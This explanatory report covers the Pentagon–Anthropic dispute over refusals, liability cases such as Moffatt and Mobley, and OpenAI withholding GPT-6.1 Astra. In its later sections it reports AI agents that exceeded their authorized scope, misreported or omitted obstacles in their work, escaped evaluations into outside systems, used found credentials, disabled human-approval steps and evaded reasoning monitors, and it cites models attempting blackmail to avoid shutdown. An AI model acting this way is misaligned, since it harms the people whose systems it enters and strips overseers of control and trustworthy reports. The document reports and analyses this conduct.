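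This reasoning could cover nearly any AI company, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law, too, requires malice. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that no company could promise safe products if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also considered the official reasons a pretext, because Hegseth had announced his decision before the review took place.

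On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Until the court acts, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on department work.

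On November 20 Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's court order, which describes only two remaining prohibitions, and with RedState's report that Anthropic did allow weapons development. Michael may have been referring to the company's ordinary commercial terms.

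### What rival suppliers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers and that they had never raised these concerns. By May 1, the department had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic, on its classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho.

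Most of these contracts are secret, but OpenAI published part of its own. OpenAI announced the deal within hours of the move against Anthropic. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons largely to existing law and department policy. It also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances. In a memo to his employees, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater". After the memo leaked, he apologized for its tone.

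OpenAI thus conceded more in the contract than Anthropic did and relied more on technical restrictions. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department accepted an arrangement that gives the supplier more practical power to interrupt the department's work than Anthropic had. A company that runs the model in the cloud can change a filter overnight, whereas Anthropic couldn't alter Claude Gov after delivery. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared more about the principle in the contract than about who could stop the software.

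### The rules on neutral AI

A separate set of federal purchasing rules also limits how much of a supplier's outlook may show in a model. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two requirements for the large language models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
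- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A supplier can also meet the second requirement by being open about its judgments, for instance by disclosing the standing instructions it gives the model. Contracts must make a supplier pay the cost of removing its model if an agency cancels because the supplier broke these rules and didn't fix the violation in a reasonable time. The order lets officials make exceptions for national security systems.

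In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Before buying a model, an agency must get basic documents, including the supplier's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's properties and a user guide. It must also have a way for users to report answers that break the rules. An agency can ask for more, such as test results or training details, but the office advised against demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's parameters.

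These rules assume that suppliers will have limits, since they require the supplier to hand over its acceptable use policy. The agency can then decide whether to accept those limits. Hegseth's "any lawful use" term goes further by ruling out even fully disclosed limits, such as the two exceptions Anthropic had stated openly.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a clause that would put a similar demand in civilian agencies' contracts. The draft would give the government the right to use an AI system for any lawful purpose. It would also prohibit the system from refusing to produce answers or analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A supplier could meet the "any lawful use" requirement by changing its contract, but it might have to retrain its model to meet the ban on refusals. It might also struggle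 to prove that the model complied, since a model can refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one.

### Refusals that somebody else chose

A buyer can want an AI to refuse some requests predictably and still object if the supplier chooses which ones. The pharmacy chain described earlier might welcome a chatbot that declines every question about doses, because it wants a pharmacist to answer them. It would object if the maker had decided that the chatbot shouldn't discuss contraception, even if those refusals were just as predictable.

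The department could have planned around Anthropic's exceptions, which were public, narrow and unchanged for two years, and other suppliers were willing to do the excluded work. It still objected to the exceptions, so predictability was not enough for this buyer. It wanted a system it could direct to any lawful task, and each limit a supplier imposes reduces that control.

Ordinary users also vote against refusals, but usually because they want an answer right then. The department asked for authority over future requests, including some it said it did not want to make.

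The department feared a model that might put something else ahead of its orders, so its demand doesn't suggest that buyers want AI with goals of its own. The dispute was over whether the developer's rules or the customer's instructions rank higher. Developers generally put their own rules first, but the department wanted its instructions to rank above everything except the law.

A refusal that Anthropic has trained into Claude is harder to classify as control or autonomy. Anthropic chose it, so the model is serving one of its principals. But to the customer, Claude looks much like a system with its own goals, because it refuses no matter what she says. She also can't easily predict what else it will refuse. Suppose an analyst has Claude sort 10,000 intercepted messages from a foreign army, and a few turn out to involve Americans. Her lawyers can read a limit in the contract beforehand and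 decide whether the job is allowed, but she may not learn about a limit in the training until the model stops at message 4,000.

A buyer worried about reliability should therefore worry more about trained refusals than about contract terms. The department negotiated over contract terms, but the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision largely because of how Anthropic trains its models. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box." This opacity is a reason for caution about every supplier's models, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

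The designation is weak evidence of how much the department valued control, because Lin found that the government acted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth's order of January 9 is better evidence, since it came before the ultimatum and applied to every supplier. However, the department had earlier bought Claude for about two years with both prohibitions in place, which suggests that it would accept some limits to get a capable model. It may have become less willing to accept them once it could get comparable models elsewhere.

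### How other customers reacted

More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company to ask what the government's actions meant for them, according to evidence in the Northern District of California case. Defense contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if the courts let them stand in full.

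These customers were reacting to the government's threat. A contractor that might lose its military business would drop Claude even if it agreed with both of Anthropic's exceptions. The agencies that cut off access within days, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, were obeying the president and would also have done so even if they agreed with the exceptions. Before the dispute, Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, according to the company's undisputed account.

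Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged while contractors were cautious. Some of the new users may have admired a company that refused to help with surveillance, while others may have just heard of Claude for the first time. Few of them would have encountered either exception, so their choice is better evidence of what they thought of Anthropic than of how they wanted an AI system to behave.

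Parts of the government also remained interested. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cybersecurity skills, according to news reports that Lin cites. The Pentagon itself used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. The Pentagon was still phasing them out and may have had no substitute ready, but it evidently didn't expect Claude to fail in the middle of that war.

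Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was reportedly more than five times higher in May than at the end of 2025. This growth shows that publicly refusing one very large customer's terms did not drive away most of the company's other customers. It doesn't show how much business Anthropic would have lost under a lasting ban, because Lin had suspended many of the measures on March 26. Lin's account doesn't identify any commercial customer that left because of the two exceptions themselves, which is unsurprising, since hardly any company needs an AI system for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

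## The Air Canada ruling and the law on who pays for an AI system's actions

In the earlier invoice example, a firm that bore the whole cost of its agent's mistakes kept a clerk to approve payments, while a firm that bore less than half did better without one. Courts and legislatures help decide how much of that cost a firm bears. One early ruling, about an Air Canada chatbot, involved a few hundred Canadian dollars.

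### A promise about a funeral fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that someone who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. But the answer linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the airline doesn't give the discount after the trip.

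Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount within a week, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot's answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still wouldn't pay the difference. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

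The case went to a body in British Columbia that handles small claims. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to prove five things:

- the company owed the customer a duty of care
- what it told the customer was untrue or misleading
- it had been careless in saying so
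- the customer reasonably relied on it
- the customer lost money as a result

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". These words are Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though people often quote them as the airline's own. He called the argument remarkable. He saw the chatbot as just a part of the website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website.

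The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check them against each other. Air Canada's defense based on the terms of its contract with passengers also failed, because it didn't give the tribunal a copy.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (He made two $10 mistakes in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favor. The damages should have been $670.88.)

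The ruling has little authority. Business Law Today notes that it came from a tribunal, not a court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, in a mailing-list exchange that appears in Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Sookman (2024) considers it an incremental step from earlier law, which had already held people liable for automated tools they programmed in advance. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't address whether a more autonomous system should be treated differently.

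An award of this size gives an airline little reason to buy a better chatbot unless many customers get the same wrong answer. If 10,000 customers each lost $650 that way, the airline would owe them $6.5 million. But Moffatt waited 15 months for the ruling, and most people wouldn't go to the trouble of bringing a claim. If one customer in a hundred did, the airline would pay $65,000, and the other customers would bear 99% of the loss.

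### When the supplier is the agent

Air Canada ran the chatbot on its own website, so the tribunal didn't have to consider who had made it. Companies buy most of their AI from someone else, and a lawsuit in California may help decide when the supplier has to pay.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that he didn't get any of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection at 1:50. Another was for a job much like the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability.

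Federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. Workday wasn't Mobley's employer or prospective employer, but Mobley argues that the company is the employers' agent because they have handed it part of the job of hiring.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this theory in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). She reasoned that rejecting applicants is a traditional function of employers, and that the law doesn't distinguish between delegating it to a person and delegating it to a machine. Otherwise, an outside recruiter who discriminated could escape liability by putting the same rules into software.

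At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical supplier that secretly designs its software to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer using the software would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the design. If the employer didn't know, it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the supplier counted as an agent.

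Lin also explained which suppliers would not be liable. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. According to Mobley, Workday's software does more than apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way", because it recommends some applicants and rejects others.

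This distinction gives suppliers a reason to sell software that does only what the customer tells it to. If a customer uses the spreadsheet to discriminate, for example, the customer alone is liable. A supplier whose product exercises judgment takes on a legal risk that the spreadsheet's maker doesn't, even if the product's judgment is usually better than the customer's. So the theory discourages autonomy, but it doesn't solve the problem Herd raised, that an obedient system will carry out terrible instructions.

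### Who controls a black box?

The theory has a difficulty: an agent normally works under its principal's control, but an employer can't see how Workday's software reaches its decisions. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can cancel the contract, turn off or reconfigure features, audit the results, and overrule the software on a particular applicant.

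But nearly every customer can cancel a contract, so this test excludes few suppliers. Chang's account depends mostly on how much weight the software has in the decision. He would put a database of candidates that doesn't score or filter them at the low end, and software that rejects people before anyone reads their applications at the high end. For software that only makes recommendations, he would look at how often recruiters follow them. If recruiters are free to disagree but almost never do, he would consider the supplier an agent.

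Workday denies that it makes decisions for anyone. A spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that customers keep full control of hiring and that the company designs its tools around human oversight. If courts accept Chang's approach, a button marked "approve" won't be enough to prove this. Workday would need recruiters to actually consider the applications, which would take up some of the time its customers bought the software to save. Chang suggests that applicants could also use a supplier's advertising against it, such as a claim that its product cuts screening time by a certain percentage.

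Chang thinks some cases fall outside the theory. A company that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download has no agreement with the employer that uses them, so only the employer would be liable. Another is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case about false statements by ChatGPT, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist who had questioned ChatGPT recognized within about 90 minutes that the answer was false, and on Chang's reading, the journalist was still making the decisions.

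The Mobley case is far from over. In 2024 Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and she decided only that he could continue the suit. She dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let him pursue claims that its software has a discriminatory effect. In May 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age claims. Chang puts the number of applications involved at about 1.1 billion. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that plaintiffs need to show little at this stage and that a court examines the evidence much more closely later.

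In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software penalizes signs of disability such as gaps in a work history, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. On November 10 Workday asked the court not to let the applicants sue as a group, arguing that they can't show the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). More than 15,000 people had joined the age claims by then, and Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that Lin will hold a hearing in March.

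Workday's argument shows how customization can protect a supplier. The company says most of its customers have never used the feature that compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting. If customers use different features and settings, applicants will find it harder to prove that one common practice harmed them, and few people can afford to sue separately over a single job application. A more steerable product might therefore expose its supplier to less liability, even if it treats applicants no more fairly.

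Chang thinks the theory is well supported because the court, the plaintiffs' lawyers and California's regulators now agree on it. The lawyers' agreement is weak evidence, since the theory helps their clients. California's rules are better evidence. Since October 2025 they have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional function of the employer on its behalf, including with an automated system. The federal government, by contrast, has withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring and told agencies to give low priority to cases about discriminatory effects. Individuals can still bring such cases themselves, so much of the pressure on suppliers will depend on whether they do.

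### California removes an excuse

Air Canada's argument also came up when California legislated on AI and liability. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators on the bill, cites the Moffatt case as an attempt to blame the AI. The bill became law and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC, a privacy organization.

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to everyone from the company that trained a model to the shop that put it on its website. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

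It is simple, but its power depends on the defenses that remain. Suppose a landlord has an AI agent manage a building's heating. During a cold week the agent turns off the heating in an apartment whose tenant is away, and a pipe bursts and ruins her furniture. If the tenant sues, the landlord can't defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But he can still argue that the pipe was already cracked, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, or that the agent's developer was mostly to blame. The tenant also still has to prove her case, usually by showing that he was careless.

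The second of these arguments could bring the excuse back in another form. The less predictable an agent is, the easier it is for the landlord to say that he couldn't have foreseen this mistake. If courts accept that, he will be better off legally if he buys an unpredictable agent. They could instead reason that anyone who gives an unpredictable agent control of the heating in winter should foresee that it might do something harmful, even if he can't tell what. The landlord would then have good reason to buy a predictable agent, or to prevent his agent from setting the temperature below 50 degrees.

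The law may change few outcomes directly. The Senate analysts knew of no defendant who had won using the excuse, and Mondaq calls the ban narrow. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill because they feared courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system's behavior. In September 2025 senators amended it to clarify which defenses and evidence defendants may still present.

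### What European makers will owe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer can be liable too.

Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects it introduces later through updates. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can't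 avoid these duties by contract, but it can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

These rules would not have helped Moffatt or Mobley. They cover death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property or data they use only for work. A company whose coding agent deletes its customer database would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

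In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the remaining cases. It would have made it easier to sue a company for carelessness involving AI. In some circumstances, once a victim had shown that a company was at fault, courts would have presumed that this fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The national laws of the EU's 27 member countries still govern these cases.

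| Rule | Who may have to pay | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | A company that uses a chatbot to inform its customers | Money a customer loses by reasonably relying on a careless answer |
| Mobley, if the theory survives | The supplier of hiring software that takes part in decisions, as well as the employer | Discrimination against applicants |
| California's AB 316 | Nobody new, but developers, modifiers and users all lose one excuse | Any harm for which they would otherwise be liable |
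| Revised EU directive | The manufacturer and, in some cases, the importer or others in the supply chain | Injury, damage to personal property, or loss of personal data because of a defect |

### Insurance and the price of testing

Companies insure against many legal liabilities, and insurance can weaken their incentive to be careful. If a landlord's insurer pays for the burst pipe and doesn't raise his premium, he has little reason to pay more for a better agent.

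Some insurers would rather not cover such losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. An insurer that adds such a clause leaves its customer to pay for that harm. Because the clauses are optional, their existence doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

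An exclusion restores the buyer's reason to be careful, but only up to the value of what the buyer owns. If the landlord's agent floods the whole building and the landlord goes bankrupt, the tenants may get nothing. They would be better off if he had insurance and his insurer had made him restrict the agent first.

A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is trying to sell cover of this kind. It has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, and it links insurance to audits against that standard. In a hypothetical example, an insurer charges a retailer $30,000 a year to cover an agent that orders stock, but only $18,000 if an auditor has tested the agent and the retailer can shut it down at any time. The retailer would save money as long as the test and the shutdown switch cost less than $12,000 a year, even if its managers thought an accident very unlikely.

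The discount makes sense only if the insurer knows that tested agents cause fewer losses, and finding out will take years of claims. Until then, a standard may reward whatever auditors can easily check. AI companies also update their models often, and an audit of one version may be weak evidence about the next.

Stricter liability can also raise insurance premiums. California's Senate analysts warned that AB 316 might increase insurance costs for public agencies that use AI by exposing them to more lawsuits. Higher premiums would give even agencies that had never been sued a reason to consider how their AI behaves.

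### Contracts that move the loss

A court may decide that the supplier must pay the victim, but the supplier and its customer can agree in advance on who will pay in the end. Chang reports that Workday negotiates such terms, called indemnities, with its more than 10,000 business customers. He thinks this answers the objection that liability will cripple the software industry. He notes that staffing agencies and recruiters have been liable as agents for decades, and those industries haven't collapsed.

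But a contract can put the loss on the party that is less able to prevent it. Suppose a hospital chain pays $150,000 a year for hiring software, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. Rejected applicants sue the chain and win $2 million. The supplier, which could have tested its software for bias, pays at most $150,000. The chain pays at least $1.85 million, although it can't see how the software works.

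If the hospital expects this, it might pay more for a supplier that accepts a higher limit or provides test results. Liability would then create demand for predictable software. But every supplier may insist on the same limit, in which case the hospital can only watch the software's results and have its recruiters check more of the applications.

Under Mobley's theory, applicants could claim the whole $2 million from the supplier, because they never signed its contract with the hospital and the contract's liability limit doesn't apply to them. The supplier would then have much more reason to test its product, unless the contract makes the hospital reimburse the supplier. A large supplier could probably insist on that term when selling to a small clinic, but would find it harder with a national hospital chain.

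However strict the law is, neither the supplier of an AI system nor the company using it will pay for a loss that nobody claims. CNA reports that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, but there have been few lawsuits, partly because many applicants don't know that software screened them. An applicant who gets an email saying that the company has chosen someone else has no reason to call a lawyer.

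### When nobody can tell which AI did it

Finding the responsible party may become harder as agents work together. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to improve his internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and the others all claim that they stayed within his instructions.

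Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identification for connecting each action of an AI agent to a responsible human. Liability can influence which agents people buy only if this identification is possible, because when victims can't show which agent harmed them, the owner of a reckless agent pays no more than the owner of a careful one.

Arbel and colleagues also think that holding humans liable won't be enough. They expect that agents running for longer with less supervision will sometimes cause harm without telling anyone, so they want the law to give the AIs themselves a reason to behave. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that humans own but AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The AIs would need its money and computing power for their goals, so the threat of damages would deter them as it deters other companies.

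For this to work, the AIs need stable goals that a fine would interfere with. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop such goals. The AIs running an A-corp would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps whose members pursued conflicting goals would waste their resources and go out of business, leaving those that each had a coherent set of goals.

Such a law would encourage competition that favors AI systems that coherently pursue their own goals, which many buyers would have reason to avoid. Under rules like AB 316, by contrast, a human or company remains responsible and wants an agent that stays within its limits. The choice between the two kinds of law could therefore affect which kind of AI is profitable.

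Arbel and colleagues argue that they are only recognizing how AIs already behave, because today's systems pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users. One reason they give is that an AI pursues a task as it understands it and develops subgoals along the way. But a contractor who misreads a blueprint and builds a wall in the wrong place isn't pursuing a goal of his own. Their other evidence, an experiment in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, is more relevant, but it shows what models do under special conditions. A buyer who can still correct an agent would have little reason to give it a bank account and something to lose.

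### Does liability change products or paperwork?

Krell argued that AB 316 would encourage companies to vet AI products carefully before using them, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The Senate analysts reasoned that a company that may have to pay for its carelessness will invest in testing and monitoring. This is the standard argument for negligence law, but their analysis gives no data on whether it holds for AI.

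A company can also respond by changing its documents. After the Moffatt ruling, Business Law Today advised companies to warn consumers about their AI tools' limitations and to train the tools to give accurate results. The warning is much cheaper than the training, since a lawyer could in a few hours write a line for Air Canada to put under its chatbot, saying that answers may be wrong and only the official fare rules count.

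It is unclear whether such a line would work. Rivers's reasoning suggests it wouldn't, because he saw no reason customers should have to check one page against another. But he rejected the airline's contract defense only because the airline hadn't produced the contract. In the mailing-list exchange, one participant wondered whether the terms had included a clause making the written contract the whole agreement, and whether that clause would hold up against a consumer in Canada. If courts enforce such clauses, companies will have less reason to fix their chatbots. The EU's directive avoids this problem for the harms it covers by barring manufacturers from using contract terms to escape liability.

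Human oversight can also be a formality, if a recruiter approves rejections without reading the applications. A court that used Chang's test could ask for the logs. If the recruiter had overruled the software only twice in 10,000 cases, the employer and the supplier would struggle to argue that she was in charge.

There is little evidence that liability has changed how AI products behave. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, an Air Canada employee said the airline would use Moffatt's complaint to update its chatbot. This shows that a complaint can lead a company to promise a repair, but not that the law prompted the promise. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for bias, but doesn't say whether it tests them more since Mobley sued. AB 316 has been in force for less than a year and the EU's rules are only now starting to apply, so neither has had much time to affect what companies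 sell.

A useful study would compare the same supplier's products in countries with different liability rules. For instance, researchers could ask airline chatbots the same 200 questions about refunds in countries where the airline must honor the answers and in countries where it needn't. If liability improves the products, the chatbots should make fewer mistakes where the answers are binding. If companies respond only with more paperwork, the chatbots there should be wrong just as often but give longer warnings.

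The first group might also refuse more often. The cheapest way for Air Canada to avoid another case like Moffatt's would be to have the chatbot answer every question about bereavement fares with a link to the official page. This would be less helpful than a correct answer, and customers would probably rate it lower, but the airline would know in advance what its chatbot would say.

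## OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Liability gives suppliers a reason to withhold unreliable products, but OpenAI gave a different reason for withholding its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it had dropped the plan because, in internal tests, the model went beyond its authorized scope and gave inaccurate accounts of its own work.

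Astra is OpenAI's most capable line of models, and Sol is a cheaper one. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on September 3. OpenAI intended its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and designed it to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

### Persistence without permission

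The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Journal, says that in tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to say accurately what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal didn't name the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how much worse it did.

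Models can get lazy when a task becomes difficult, and one advantage of GPT-6.1 Astra was that it did so less. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure it did nothing unsafe or unauthorized.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile last month's payments, and one of the files is locked. The agent might give up and leave the job half done, or it might be persistent in the wrong way and finish by opening the file with a colleague's password. The bookkeeper would probably prefer an agent that tells her about the locked file and asks what to do.

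Jain's account of this one model fits the warning on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that initiative is hard to separate from a tendency to push past obstacles. But OpenAI treated the overreach as a defect serious enough to withhold the model, even though it was better at finishing its work.

The inaccurate reports would have been harder for customers to deal with than the overreach, because buyers punish only what they detect. If the agent used the colleague's password and reported only that the accounts balanced, the bookkeeper would not know to complain. OpenAI's testers could compare the model's actions with its reports, but few customers have time to do that.

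### The summer's incidents

OpenAI made the decision after its agents had repeatedly accessed systems without permission over several months. In July, agents escaped one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports.

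On September 20, a research model in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had set it up to work offline. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

The agents in these incidents were experimental or under test, and none was working for a customer. The model in the September 20 incident wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI had seen what could happen when an agent with internet access exceeds its scope, just before it had to decide whether to sell an agent with that fault.

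### What customers got instead

OpenAI held back only GPT-6.1 Astra from the new generation. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference, the day after confirming the Astra decision. In late October, OpenAI published safety tests for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI gave no new date for GPT-6.1 Astra. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

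If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, customers would have had an upgraded Astra 17 to 47 days sooner, depending on the release date. In the meantime they could use GPT-6 Astra. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI would give up a few weeks' sales of an upgrade to avoid selling a less controllable agent, but not what it would do if a fix took a year and a competitor had a better model on the market.

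OpenAI advertised both autonomy and control in GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company called it its most capable model for complex professional projects and said the documents and spreadsheets it produces follow the user's directions more closely. Webtekno adds that early testers needed fewer rounds of revision when coding, and that OpenAI priced the model 20% below GPT-6 Astra.

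GPT-6.2 Astra did not behave clearly better than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The two performed about equally on most tests of whether a model does what people intend, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. An agent with this fault might tell a bookkeeper that the accounts are finished without mentioning that one file was locked. These results come from OpenAI's account of its safety tests, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Because OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the results don't show how much it improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, the version OpenAI withheld.

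GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. Both findings make its good results less reassuring. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading while the risks grow.

Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had meanwhile resumed training its most capable systems, but only after cutting off their internet access. Like Replit's changes after its agent deleted a database, this limits the damage a disobedient model can do without making the model more obedient.

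### A model that was already on sale

OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model. Its launch page told customers they could trust the model's judgment more than before and hand over more of their work. As evidence, OpenAI described a test based on lessons from the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks without the commercial product's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

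OpenAI also ran both models through tens of thousands of simulated tasks and counted serious violations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts. In one case, GPT-6 Astra read Slack messages using a login credential it had found. In another, it turned off the requirement for a person to approve each action, then scheduled an automation.

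The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and got the opposite ranking. AISI gave the models a simulated security test and recorded whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. These were supply chain attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in software that other people will install.

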